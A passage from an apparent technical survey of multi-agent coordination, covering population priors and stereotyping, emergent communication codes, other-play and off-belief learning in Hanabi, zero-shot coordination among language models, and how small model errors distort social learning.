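| All three | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

Each new row needs only the row above it and the new protestor's probability, so the police never have to list all the combinations.

Sonu and colleagues proved that their method does not make plans worse if the problem has this structure. With five protestors and three steps of planning, both methods found equally good plans, but the ordinary method took 2,480 seconds and theirs took 18. By also sampling what the police might observe, they could plan for more than 1,000 protestors in about four and a half hours. The method still keeps a separate model of each protestor, and it assumes that their choices are independent once the state of the protests is known. If protestors arrange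 to go together, the method underestimates the chance of very large and very small crowds.

An agent can go further and model only a sample. Eck, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems*, borrow this idea from opinion polls. Their agents are firefighting robots that can't communicate and sometimes leave to refill their tanks. Each robot models some of the others of a given type and assumes that the rest of that type behave in the same proportions. To estimate those proportions to within e, a robot with N neighbours of that type must model at least

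n = N(t/2e)² / (N − 1 + (t/2e)²)

of them, where t is about 2 for 95 percent confidence. For 50 neighbours and an error of 0.1, that is 34, so the robot saves little. If it accepts an error of 0.2, 18 are enough. The savings are much greater in large populations, because the required sample barely grows with N. Even among a million agents of one type, an error of 0.1 requires only about 100 models. As with any poll, the bound relies on random sampling, and the nearest robots may not be typical.

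Learning agents can use counts too. *Many Agent Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2021) trained agents in settings with up to a hundred others. A follow-up, *Latent Interactive A2C for Improved RL in Open Many-Agent Systems* (2023), has the agent keep a single belief about how often the population takes each action. This is like a belief about the bias of Aumann's coin, but with more than two possible outcomes. If the agent starts with one imaginary observation of each of three actions and then sees counts of 50, 30 and 20, it expects the next agent to take the first action with probability 51/103.

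Anonymity works for the police, but it would be of little use to the speaker in a reference game. A speaker that knows only that two of 25 listeners are colour-blind still doesn't know which words to use with its current listener.

### When a prior becomes a stereotype

An agent that starts from the type distribution judges a stranger by what others like them have done. The objection is that this is how stereotypes work. The usual reply is that the prior only matters at the start, and that evidence about the individual should quickly replace it. In the first example, two failures raise the probability of colour-blindness from 8 to 90 percent. Hawkins and colleagues stress that experience with a partner can override what an agent expects of the community. The agent also has to start from some belief, and the alternatives aren't neutral. Without information about the population, it may assume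 that everyone is like itself.

The reply is reasonable but incomplete, because an agent can still treat people from different groups differently for the same behaviour. Suppose the speaker can see which of two groups a listener belongs to, and 8 percent of the first group and 1 percent of the second are colour-blind. After one failure, the probability that the listener is colour-blind is 47 percent in the first group and 9 percent in the second. The speaker switches to shape words with the first listener and keeps using colour words with the second. These are the best choices on average in each group. But a colour-blind member of the second group has to fail twice before the speaker adapts, and if they only meet for one or two rounds, it never does. After three failures the probabilities are 99 and 91 percent, and the difference no longer matters.

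How quickly the prior gives way also depends on how much the agent thinks members of a group differ. Suppose it estimates a person's expertise from n observations, each with a random error of variance σ², and believes that expertise within the group has variance τ². The weight it should give to the person's own record is

n / (n + σ²/τ²),

and the rest goes to the group average. If τ² equals σ², one observation already gets half the weight. If the agent believes that the group is nearly uniform and sets τ² to a twentieth of σ², it takes 20 observations to get that far. An agent can therefore know a group's average exactly and still stereotype its members, because it underestimates how much they vary.

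The prior may also prevent the agent from seeing the evidence that would correct it. In the population where 30 percent are colour-blind, a purely greedy speaker uses only shape words. The other 70 percent of listeners then succeed 85 percent of the time instead of a possible 95 percent, and nothing they do can show the speaker its mistake. Similarly, a chatbot that takes an expert for a novice will give a simple explanation, which the expert will understand, so the chatbot gets no sign of its mistake. The reply to the objection therefore works only if the agent sometimes probes.

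The experiment by Park and colleagues suggests that information about groups can be a poor substitute for information about the person. A method that predicted expertise from a fixed profile, including demographics and attitudes, was off by 1.25 points on average, which is worse than calling everyone a novice. Their own system also did worse when its ten examples came from other users, probably because typing habits vary so much between people. They warn that the system could be biased against people with motor impairments or an unfamiliar keyboard. These people may type technical terms slowly for reasons unrelated to expertise, and more typing of the same kind would only make the system more confident in its mistake. A direct question about the subject would give it evidence that doesn't depend on typing speed.

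## The view that shared codes and conventions can replace models of minds

According to this view, much of coordination relies on shared codes and conventions, and agents that share a code don't need to represent each other's beliefs. A driver who stops at a red light, for example, doesn't need to know what other drivers believe or how well they see, because they have all learned the same response to the same signal. By contrast, a speaker who may be facing a colour-blind listener can model that listener by estimating which words they will understand.

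The philosopher David Lewis gave the idea its standard model, the signalling game, in 1969. A sender observes the state of the world and chooses a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act, and both gain if the act suits the state. With two states and two signals, two codes work perfectly, so the agents only need to settle on the same one. They can do this by trial and error if they practise together, even if their senses differ and neither agent knows it.

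### Codes learned across different senses

Pitzer and Mihai (2026), in *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities*, trained pairs of neural networks to communicate. The sender gets a sound, such as barking, and the receiver picks the matching picture from several candidates. They exchange strings of 0s and 1s until the receiver chooses, and training adjusts both networks towards whatever led to correct choices. In other pairs, trained for comparison, both networks got sounds.

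| Symbols per message | Sound to picture | Sound to sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 36% |
| 5 | 70% | 87% |
| 10 | 81% | 82% |
| 30 | 83% | 83% |
| 50 | 85% | 87% |

The difference in senses mattered most when messages had five symbols. With ten or more, the mixed pairs did almost as well as pairs that shared a sense, so longer messages can make up for much of the mismatch. The size of the gap at five symbols is uncertain because the sound-to-sound pairs did worse with ten symbols than with five, which suggests that results varied by several points from run to run.

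Flipping the last symbol of the message for a heart shape reduced accuracy to chance, but that symbol had no fixed meaning, because its effect depended on the symbols around it. A newcomer therefore could not learn these codes one symbol at a time. The sender's messages also still reflected how it heard the world. It used similar messages for low-pitched sounds, although a receiver that sees pictures has no use for pitch.

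Pitzer and Mihai then took a hearing sender that had trained with a picture-viewing receiver and paired it with a new receiver that could also hear. Although the two shared a sense, their accuracy was only 9.2 percent, no better than guessing, because the new receiver had learned its code with a different sender. Accuracy rose to 53.3 percent after two more passes through the training data and to 84.2 percent after 100. Meanwhile, the sender's accuracy with its old partner fell from 82.5 to 71.2 percent.

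After 15 epochs the sender did fairly well with both partners, reaching 75.4 percent accuracy with the new one and 77.7 percent with the old one. Accuracy with the new partner jumped after the first exchange of messages, and Pitzer and Mihai suggest the sender may have used the reply to identify its partner. If so, training a code for two kinds of receiver produced a simple partner model that nobody had designed.

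These agents learned from a shared measure of success. Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026) removed that measure in *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, so their agents never find out whether they have understood each other.

1. Both agents see the same photograph, cropped and flipped differently, through visual networks that stay fixed.
2. The speaker proposes a caption c*, made of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100. The tokens have no meaning at the start.
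3. The listener produces its own caption c and accepts the speaker's with probability min(1, p(v | c*) / p(v | c)). Here v is what the listener sees, and p(v | c) is how likely its own model makes that given the caption.
4. The listener learns from whichever caption it kept, and the agents swap roles.

The listener accepts a proposed caption half the time if that caption makes what the listener sees half as likely as the listener's own caption does. Although the listener never estimates what the speaker saw or meant, the agents developed captions that carried visual information. The table shows how often one agent could use the other's caption to find the right photograph among ten. The similarity score is a correlation that measures whether the two visual networks represent the same pairs of pictures as similar.

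| Visual networks | Similarity | Right photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of DINOv2 | 1.00 | 75.5% |
| A larger and a smaller DINOv2 | 0.42 | 62.0% |
| DINOv2 and MAE | 0.07 | 35.5% |

The least similar pair also shared fewer and vaguer captions, and its code worked better for one agent than the other. The DINOv2 agent matched photographs to its partner's captions correctly 70 percent of the time, and the MAE agent 48 percent. These figures are rough because each pairing had only three training runs.

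Agreement alone is little evidence that such a code works. When the researchers made listeners accept every proposal, the two agents' captions still resembled each other closely. But the agents used only three or four different captions, compared with about 90 before, and found the right photograph 16 percent of the time. The code had stayed informative because listeners checked proposals against their own perception.

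Earlier work had shown that joint training can produce an accurate shared code when messages are richer. *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks* (Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues, 2023) added small trainable communication layers to seven existing vision networks that differed in design, training data or training goal. The sender described one of 64 pictures with a list of 16 numbers. Pairs of different networks picked the right picture 95 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for pairs of the same kind. A community of all seven learned a common code that worked 97 percent of the time.

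A newcomer could learn the community's code without the other agents changing. With messages of 64 numbers, it always reached at least 90 percent accuracy, and it did so faster than the whole community could have learned a new code. This is good evidence for the view in populations that grow slowly, since one established code can serve many kinds of agent. But each newcomer needed practice games with known answers, and the code was less reliable on unfamiliar material. On photographs of faces, pairs of different kinds of agent were right 48 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for pairs of the same kind.

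### Do different networks come to represent the world alike?

Agents would find a common code more easily if their networks already represented the world in similar ways. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that networks' representations converge as the networks become more capable, even when some are trained on pictures and others on text, because they all model the same world.

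If that were fully true, agents could translate between their representations without practising together. Mahaut and colleagues point to a method by Luca Moschella and colleagues that does this for some networks. The method describes each object by its similarity to a set of reference objects. Suppose a network gives a fox a similarity of 0.8 to a dog and 0.1 to a truck. Another network may use completely different internal coordinates but arrive at nearly the same two similarities, so the pair (0.8, 0.1) can represent a fox in both. The agents still have to agree on the reference objects.

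The success of this method is evidence for convergence, and so is the ease with which Mahaut's dissimilar networks learned to communicate. The similarity scores that Ochiai and colleagues measured are evidence against it, since they were far below 1 even for two networks from the same family. Those scores are based on a single summary of each picture, so other parts of the networks may agree more.

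The two studies also seem to disagree about how much similarity matters. Communication got worse as Ochiai's networks became less alike, but Mahaut and colleagues found no significant link between similarity and success. One likely reason is that nearly all of Mahaut's pairs did so well that success varied little. Another is that their training passed the receiver's errors back to the sender, which let the added layers learn to translate between dissimilar networks. Similarity probably matters more for agents that cannot train together, such as strangers.

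Convergence can also result from communication. Ohmer, Marino and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Influence Between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, built agents that were especially sensitive to the colour, size or shape of simple objects. The agents' messages conveyed 87 percent of the information about the attribute they perceived best and 47 percent of that about the others. The sender's bias influenced the code more than the receiver's did. When the agents could adjust their visual networks while they played, most partners with different biases came to represent the objects more similarly.

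Human and machine vision still differ in ways that affect a shared code. Neural networks have modelled activity in the visual cortex and human judgements of similarity with some success. But when Ohmer and colleagues trained an ordinary network to classify their objects, it represented differences in colour far more accurately than differences in size or shape. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people and standard vision networks pictures such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People mostly went by shape and called it a cat, while the networks mostly classified it as an elephant. Later and larger networks rely more on shape. A person and a machine can therefore use a word in the same way for a long time and then apply it differently to an unusual picture. Similarly, Corona and colleagues' speaker failed more often when its listeners had a different vision network.

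### The lever game and other-play

All these codes required practice with the partner or with somebody who already knew the code. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of working with a new partner without any prior practice or agreement. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If both pull the same lever, they score 1.0 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they score nothing.

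Developers usually train cooperative agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with a copy of itself. Suppose that early in training the agent happens to pull lever 4 slightly more often than the others. Its copy does too, so lever 4 is rewarded more often and both learn to pull it even more. The pair soon earns 1.0 every time. An agent from another training run will have settled on one of the nine good levers just as accidentally. The two agents match with a probability of 1/9, so they earn 0.11 on average. They could have earned 0.9 by both pulling the lever with that reward, but agents learn to avoid it in self-play because copies earn a higher reward by matching on one of the nine others.

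Other-play changes the training partner. In every practice game it relabels the copy's levers at random, using only relabellings that leave the rules and payoffs unchanged. There are 9! = 362,880 ways to rearrange the nine good levers, while the 0.9 lever always stays where it is. An agent that favours lever 4 now matches its partner only one time in nine, but one that pulls the 0.9 lever always matches, so the agent learns to pull it. In symbols, other-play looks for the policy π that maximises

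E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ],

where J is the expected payoff, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' parts of the policy, and φ is a relabelling drawn at random from the game's symmetries.

More generally, if n levers pay r each and nothing else distinguishes them, two strangers who each choose one of them earn r/n on average. The 0.9 lever is the best choice because 0.9/1 is more than 1/9, and it would still be best if it paid only 0.12.

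Hu and colleagues argue that if one designer uses other-play, no other method would serve the partner's designer better. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) calls their proof informal and states the problem precisely. One difficulty is that other-play can leave ties between strategies. Suppose two agents are rewarded only if they pull the same lever, and the three levers give rewards of 1, 1 and 0.5. Under other-play, pulling one of the better levers gives an average reward of 0.5, the same as pulling the third. Other-play may therefore train one agent to pull the third lever and another to pull a better one, and those two agents will never match.

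The same problem appears in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own, and can give a limited number of hints about colours and numbers. Agents trained by self-play turn the hints into private signals. One agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another training run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Such agents averaged 24.0 out of 25 points with their training partners and 2.5 with agents from other runs.

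Hanabi's rules treat all colours alike, so other-play can shuffle the colours during training. This raised the average score when separately trained agents played together from 2.5 to 15.3. When the agents were also trained to predict which of their own cards were playable, the average was 22.1 with other-play and 17.7 without it. Twenty people from a board game club averaged 15.75 when playing with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

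Other-play is limited because a designer has to supply the list of symmetries and because some private conventions survive the shuffling. For example, one other-play agent used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

### Off-belief learning

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) prevents such conventions without a list of symmetries. The agent interprets its partner's past actions as if the partner had chosen them at random, but assumes that both will act well from now on. If the partner points out a green card, the agent learns that the card is green, because this would be true even if the partner had picked the card at random. The agent draws no conclusion from the partner's choice to mention that card.

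Formally, the agent's belief in a possible history τ of the game is proportional to

P(τ) · ∏ P(o_t | τ),

where o_t is what the agent observed at time t. An interactive POMDP's update has an additional factor for how likely the partner's action is under each model of its mind. Off-belief learning leaves that factor out, so the agent relies only on its observation function and the rules of the game.

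A small game shows the effect. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, with equal probability. She can end the game for a joint payoff of 1, switch on a light that Bob can see, leave it off, or, for a loss of 5, remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself. Bob can then name the animal, for a gain of 10 if he is right and a loss of 10 if he is wrong, or decline for a gain of 0.5.

- With an agreed code, such as "light on means cat", they earn 10.
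- An off-belief Bob learns nothing from the light, because a random Alice would have switched it on as often for a dog as for a cat. A guess has an expected payoff of 0, so he declines for 0.5.
- An off-belief Alice predicts this. If she removes the wall, Bob will name the animal correctly and they will earn 10 − 5 = 5, so that is what she does.

A level-1 player in level-k reasoning would do worse. It would assume that Bob keeps acting at random even after he sees the animal, so it would consider removing the wall a waste of 5 and end the game for 1. Off-belief learning avoids this by treating only the partner's past actions as random.

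Hu and colleagues proved that, for a given starting assumption and a given degree of randomness in its choices, the method has exactly one solution. Separately trained agents therefore arrive at the same policy, apart from training errors. But by giving up conventions, they lose whatever those conventions would have added to their score, which is half the payoff in the cat and dog game. In Hanabi, agents that relied only on the literal content of hints scored 20.92, about three points below agents with private conventions playing among themselves.

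Designers can recover some of that loss by repeating the procedure. A level-2 agent interprets past actions as if a level-1 agent had taken them. If its partner passes up a move that looks good, the level-2 agent infers that the partner knows a reason not to make it. Higher levels bring back reasoning about what others know, but every agent assumes the same standard partner, so none has to estimate what its actual partner is like.

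### Recent tests with strangers

In *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, Mirakhor (2026) compared these methods in two-player Hanabi and added a new one, BEACON. SAD is a self-play method.

| Method | With training partner | Same method, separate training | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 7.15 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 11.84 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 4.44 |
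| BEACON | 24.16 | 24.13 | 13.48 |

Off-belief learning almost solves the problem for agents that all use it, but it fails with most others. Its agents interpret a partner's moves as if the partner used the same method, and this assumption is wrong for agents with different habits. Yet 30 people who had never played Hanabi scored 17.02 on average with the off-belief agent, 17.48 with BEACON and 2.14 with SAD. Beginners have no Hanabi conventions and probably take hints at face value, which may be why they play well with an agent that has no arbitrary conventions.

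BEACON moves back towards modelling the population. It groups recorded games by the conventions that players followed, trains a specialist in each convention, and then trains one agent to play well with all of them. It also trains belief models, which predict the cards a player holds from what that player has seen, and uses them to simulate how a game would continue with different specialists. When paired with agents trained by other methods, BEACON averaged 13.48 with these simulations and 11.55 without them, but the difference was within the reported spread. The clearer benefit was that the full method needed only about a third as much training. Mirakhor argues that robust coordination requires explicit reasoning about hidden beliefs. The results only partly support this, because other-play scored 11.84 with other methods without belief models.

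Language models have a different kind of common ground, because they have all learned from human text. People often use common ground to coordinate. For example, they choose somewhere famous when asked where they would meet a friend in New York if the two hadn't agreed on a place. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do the same in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*. They gave pairs of models the rules of the cat and dog game and told them to play in a way that would work well with an unfamiliar partner.

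Most pairs scored far below the safe payoff of 5. Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that a light that is on usually stands for the first option, the cat, while GPT-5.2 reasoned that a light is a warning and so means the dog. Each called its own reading natural. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, usually removed the wall, so greater general ability did not bring better coordination. Newer models did not reliably improve either, as GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

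The models did not have stable conventions of their own either. When GPT-5.2 was told that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall less often, with the rate falling from about 75 to 5 percent of games. Instead, it switched the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so its partner could not use the light to identify the animal.

A variant of the lever game shows how labels can also hinder coordination. One lever paid 1.01, slightly more than the others, while a big red arrow pointed to another. Researchers asked models to write programs to play the game. Gemini 3 Pro's programs reliably chose the higher payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5's chose the arrow in all six runs. Either rule would have worked if every model had followed it. Alphabetical order, another popular rule, can also lead agents to different choices, because "cat" comes before "dog" in English but "Hund" comes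 before "Katze" in German.

Hayler and colleagues found a partial remedy in a short principle that all developers could put in their agents' instructions. It tells the agent to avoid any signal or division of roles that it could swap for an equally good one, which is close to other-play expressed in ordinary language. With this principle, the pairs consistently removed the wall and earned 5. It reduced failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But it also made agents too cautious. They kept taking the safe option in games where they could have built up a convention with their partners as they played.

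### Where shared codes fail

Methods for coordinating with strangers need less common ground than a trained code, but they still need some. Other-play works only if both agents recognise the same symmetries, and agents with different senses may not. If one of the nine levers that pay 1.0 is red, other-play leads an agent that sees colour to pull it, because it is unique. A colour-blind agent can't tell those nine levers apart, so it pulls the remaining lever, which pays 0.9. A mixed pair therefore always earns nothing, although two agents of the same type coordinate perfectly.

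If 8 percent of the population is colour-blind, agents that meet at random earn 0.92² × 1 + 0.08² × 0.9 ≈ 0.85 on average. They would earn 0.9 if those who see colour ignored it. Ignoring colour is better whenever more than about 5 percent are colour-blind. Choosing the right rule therefore requires knowledge of others' perception, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary, although a designer could supply that knowledge once for all agents.

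Agents that share the same policy can also fail to coordinate. Hayler and colleagues describe a video of two Waymo self-driving cars at a narrow passage, each waiting for the other to go. Yielding works well with human drivers, who then go first, but two cars that both yield get stuck. They need a rule that gives them different roles, such as letting the northbound car go first. Cars from different makers can use such a rule only if their makers have agreed on it.

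The most serious weakness is that a code can fail without any sign that something is wrong. When Pitzer and Mihai's sender met its new receiver, every message was still a valid string of 0s and 1s, and the receiver still chose an answer. Similarly, if Alice uses "light on" to mean "cat" but Bob thinks it means "dog", the signal seems clear to him. He confidently names the wrong animal, and they lose 10. If they learn the result, they can correct the code, but in many real tasks they learn it late or never. An agent with a model of its partner can at least consider whether the partner might read the signal differently.

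A community with a stable code and regular practice can largely do without models of minds. But an agent meeting a partner for the first time has to decide whether to trust the code, which depends on how many others share it. In the cat and dog game, suppose Alice follows one code, a share s of possible partners follow the same code, and the rest read the light the opposite way. Signalling has an expected payoff of 10s − 10(1 − s), which is higher than the safe payoff of 5 from removing the wall only if s is above 0.75. If Alice estimates that s is 80 percent, she will signal and expect 6. If s is actually 70 percent, the expected payoff is only 4, and she would have done better to remove the wall.

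## How much harm a slightly wrong model of the population does

Alice misestimated the share of partners who follow her code, but lost only one point on average as a result. A rough model of the population is good enough when errors have such small effects. Errors can build up, however, when agents learn from each other over many rounds, because each agent's behaviour becomes evidence for the rest. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020) proved in *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning* that an arbitrarily small error about the type distribution can leave nearly everyone certain of something false. This is a serious problem for the view that agents should rely on a model of the population. Its defenders can reply that the result holds only under certain conditions, some of which a designer can change.

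### Learning from strangers' choices

In the model, a very large population wants to know a fixed fact, such as how safe a new product is, which can take any value within a range. Each agent gets one private signal about the product's safety at the start. In every later round, each agent decides whether to buy, then meets a random other agent and sees what that agent chose. An agent's choice depends on its beliefs about safety and on its type, such as its tolerance for risk. Agents never see how their own choices turn out, which fits products whose effects on health take decades to appear.

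Agents that know the type distribution learn the truth. The less safe the product, the more agents get bad signals and decline to buy in the first round. More agents then meet non-buyers, so fewer buy in the second round, and so on. In every round, the share of non-buyers is higher for a less safe product, and Frick and colleagues proved that this difference does not vanish in the long run. An agent that has met enough others can work out how safe the product is from the share of non-buyers.

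Now suppose all agents believe in the same slightly wrong type distribution and take it to be common knowledge. Three theorems describe what happens.

1. For any true distribution and any safety level, there is an arbitrarily small error that makes almost all agents certain of that level in the long run, whatever the true level is.
2. Other errors do less damage. But if the true and believed distributions are different and both sufficiently smooth (analytic, in mathematical terms), the agents' final beliefs can take only finitely many values. A whole range of safety levels then leads to the same belief.
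3. If safety can take only finitely many levels, small enough errors do no harm. The more finely the levels divide the range, the smaller the error must be, and the tolerance shrinks to zero.

This happens because agents' beliefs gradually come to depend less on whether the product is actually safe. Each agent has only one private signal but keeps observing others, so its belief depends more and more on what they do. Those actions depend on the product's safety only through the other agents' own beliefs.

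In the long run, a belief lasts only if it leads to the behaviour that agents expect to see. Let F(x) be the true share of types below x, and F̂(x) the share that agents believe in. If everyone is certain of a safety level at which types below x don't buy, agents expect a share F̂(x) of non-buyers and see a share F(x). Except at the ends of the range, a lasting belief must therefore satisfy

F̂(x) = F(x).

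The true safety of the product does not appear in this equation. If agents know the distribution, every cut-off x satisfies the equation, and the initial private signals determine which cut-off the population reaches. If agents are slightly wrong about the distribution, there may be only one solution.

### A worked example of drift

Suppose risk tolerance runs from 0 to 1 and the true share of types below x is x. The safest possible product has a cut-off of 0.1 and the least safe has one of 0.9. For cut-offs in this range, agents believe that the share of types below x is x + 0.05(x − 0.3). They slightly underrate how much people differ, since they think 84 percent of people are between 0.1 and 0.9 when the true figure is 80 percent. Their estimate of the share below a cut-off is never off by more than 0.03.

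Suppose agents fit their belief each round to the previous round's behaviour. If they start at the correct cut-off of 0.8, then 80 percent don't buy. They expected 82.5 percent, so they conclude that the product is a little safer than they thought and move to a cut-off of 0.776. Now 77.6 percent don't buy, but they expected 80 percent, so they adjust again. Each round divides the cut-off's distance from 0.3 by 1.05, so the distance halves about every 14 rounds.

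| Round | Starting cut-off 0.8 | Starting cut-off 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

At 0.3 the agents see exactly what they expect, so nothing they observe can reveal the error.

This example is a heuristic, not the paper's proof, and it exaggerates how fast the cut-off falls. The Bayesian agents in the paper eventually behave as if they fit their beliefs to the average of everything they have seen. With that rule, the same arithmetic gives agents that start at 0.8 a cut-off of about 0.65 after 1,000 rounds. The number of rounds must grow about two-million-fold to halve the distance to 0.3. The theorem concerns the limit, and a population with an error of this size may never get close to it unless its members give much more weight to recent behaviour.

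Where beliefs end up depends on the kind of error. If agents overrate how much people differ, instead of underrating it, beliefs move away from 0.3. A population that starts at 0.4 reaches 0.9 after about 35 rounds and concludes that the product is as unsafe as it could be. Frick and colleagues conjecture that their full model also leads to extreme beliefs in this case, but they did not prove it.

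Fake recommendations push beliefs in one direction only. Suppose 5 percent of the agents are fakes who always recommend the product, and the others believe only 4 percent are. The others keep seeing slightly fewer refusals than they expect, so their cut-off falls by about 1 percent per round. After about 200 rounds, agents that started at 0.8 believe the product is as good as it could be. If these agents knew the true share of fakes, the fakes would have no lasting effect.

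Such errors are common. Frick and colleagues cite studies in which people underestimated wealth inequality and overestimated how far apart political opinions are. People also tend to project their own characteristics onto others, so different people make different errors. Even if these errors average out to the true distribution, the population's average belief can still end up far from the truth.

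### Why a single learner is usually safer

A single agent that watches the world directly rarely has this problem. Robert Berk proved in 1966 that a Bayesian whose hypotheses are all false comes to believe the one that best predicts the data, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For example, if a coin is fair but the agent considers only 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 as the probability of heads, it will settle on 0.6. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) gives a modern version, in which the total probability of hypotheses that fit worse than the best one by at least a fixed margin shrinks exponentially.

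Suppose such a learner makes the same mistake as the agents in the drift example, but the behaviour it watches doesn't depend on anyone's changing beliefs. If the true share of non-buyers is always 80 percent, the learner settles on a cut-off of 0.776. The error is at most 0.03 for any starting point in the range. In the population, the first adjustment is equally small, but everyone then acts on it, which changes the data.

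Berk's result doesn't guarantee that the agent's belief settles on one model. If the agent considers only biases of 0.25 and 0.75, both fit a fair coin equally well, and its belief swings forever between near certainty in one and near certainty in the other. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) adds that when several explanations fit equally well, an arbitrarily small error can change which one a single learner comes to believe. In its example, the error determines whether the learner blames herself or her circumstances.

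A single learner can also deprive itself of evidence. *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2021) considers a person who seeks feedback on her ability. She hears good news with probability γω + β, where ω is her ability, γ is the effort she puts into getting informative feedback, and β is the part that doesn't depend on ability. Suppose her ability is 0.3, she thinks it could be either 0.3 or 0.6, and she believes β is 0.19 when it is 0.20.

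- With γ = 0.5, she hears good news 35 percent of the time. She would expect 34 percent if her ability were low and 49 percent if it were high, so she concludes correctly that it is low.
- With γ = 0.02, she hears good news 20.6 percent of the time. She would expect 19.6 percent with low ability and 20.2 percent with high ability, so high ability now fits better.

If effort has no downside for her, she keeps γ high and a small error does no harm. If it has even a slight downside, she puts in less effort as she becomes more confident, because further feedback is worth less to her. The feedback then becomes so weak that the error in β outweighs it. Frick and colleagues proved that if she would always have learned the truth without the error, then with it she will become certain of the highest ability she considers possible, whatever her real ability.

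### The assumption that separates fragile from robust learning

Social learning can also withstand small errors. In *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models*, Bohren and Hauser (2021) study agents who act one after another, see all earlier actions and try to learn which of two states is true. They prove that agents whose models are close enough to correct almost surely learn the truth, even if the agents are wrong about their signals, each other's preferences or how others reason.

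Their agents can also sometimes cope with large errors. In one example, some agents slant their private signals towards one state and the rest read theirs correctly, but neither group knows that the other reads signals differently. If half of the agents are biased, everyone who learns from others still reaches the truth, even when the biased agents treat a signal that implies a probability of 0.3 for their favoured state as if it implied about 0.6. If only a fifth are biased, they also reach the truth however strong the bias is.

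The result depends on an assumption that Bohren and Hauser call uniformly informative actions. However confident the population becomes, some action must remain more likely in one state than in the other, and agents must know this. One way to satisfy the assumption is to include some "autarkic" agents, who act only on their own private signals, so their actions keep providing new evidence about the state. In the example with biased agents, 10 percent of the population is autarkic.

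Without that assumption, the same kind of sequential learning becomes fragile. Agents who see a long public record mostly follow it, so their actions reveal less and less about their own signals. Even a tiny error about others' preferences can then outweigh the little information in each new action. Frick and colleagues' 2021 paper shows that this can happen even with finitely many states. Learning through random private meetings is less fragile in this respect, because agents still treat others' actions as strong evidence about the state.

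| How agents learn | Possible states | Does fresh evidence keep coming in? | Effect of a tiny error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, with free signals | A continuous range | Yes | Small |
| Random meetings | A continuous range | No | Can ruin learning |
| Random meetings | Finitely many | No | None below a threshold |
| Public record of actions | Finitely many | No | Can ruin learning |
| Public record with autarkic agents | Two | Yes | None below a threshold |

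How much harm a slightly wrong model does therefore depends mainly on whether the evidence still varies with the state at every level of confidence. Having few possible states can also protect learning, but only when agents meet at random.

Fresh evidence helps only in proportion to its strength. Suppose that in the drift example a share a of the agents know the true type distribution and also know how many others are wrong about it. They can work out the correct cut-off x* from what they see, and they act on it. The other agents then settle at

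0.3 + (x* − 0.3) · a/(a + 0.05).

If x* is 0.8, they end up at 0.70 when 20 percent of the population is well informed, at 0.55 when 5 percent is, and at 0.38 when 1 percent is. Any informed minority prevents a complete breakdown, and for a minority of a given size, the remaining error shrinks to zero as the agents' error about types does. But when the minority is small, most of the harm remains. Frick and colleagues found the same pattern when agents keep receiving private signals. Beliefs then depend on the truth again, but only slightly if the signals are weak.

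The informed agents also need to know exactly how many others are misinformed. If they misjudge that number even slightly, what they see no longer matches what they expect, and they start adjusting their beliefs too. The only belief that leaves them with no surprises is the one the misinformed agents hold. Both groups can then end up certain of the same falsehood, even if very few agents were misinformed about types to begin with. An agent that knows the type distribution can therefore still go wrong by misjudging other agents' models.

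Errors about which actions are visible can have similar effects. *Social Learning with Selective Sampling* (Zhao, 2026) studies platforms that show some choices more often than others. Suppose a platform shows 80 percent of purchases and 20 percent of refusals, and a user sees 80 purchases and 30 refusals. Dividing by the display rates gives about 100 purchases and 150 refusals, so most people refused. Zhao proved that agents who know the display rates can correct for them and learn the truth. But an arbitrarily small error about the rates can prevent learning, because agents may take a missing record as proof of a particular choice when it is missing only by chance. Agents may still be able to tolerate some error on any given platform, but no tolerance above zero works for all platforms.

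### When underrating others helps

Agents can also be wrong about how much others know. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2024), in *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning*, study agents who act in turn, see all earlier actions and each have a private signal about which of two states is true. The chance of a signal strong enough to put one state's probability below a small number q is roughly proportional to q^α, so strong signals are rarer when α is higher. Agents read their own signals correctly but believe everyone else's exponent is α̃. If α̃ is higher than α, they underestimate how much others know, which Arieli and colleagues call condescension.

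After n agents in a row have chosen the same action, the next agent gives the opposite state a probability of about n^(−1/α̃). It chooses differently only if its own signal is strong enough to outweigh this belief.

- If the run is wrong, the chance of this is about n^(−α/α̃).
- If the run is right, the chance is only about n^(−(α+1)/α̃), because strong signals for a false state are rarer.

A run can last forever only if these chances have a finite sum over all n, so the exponent's absolute value must be greater than 1. The results for α = 2 are below.

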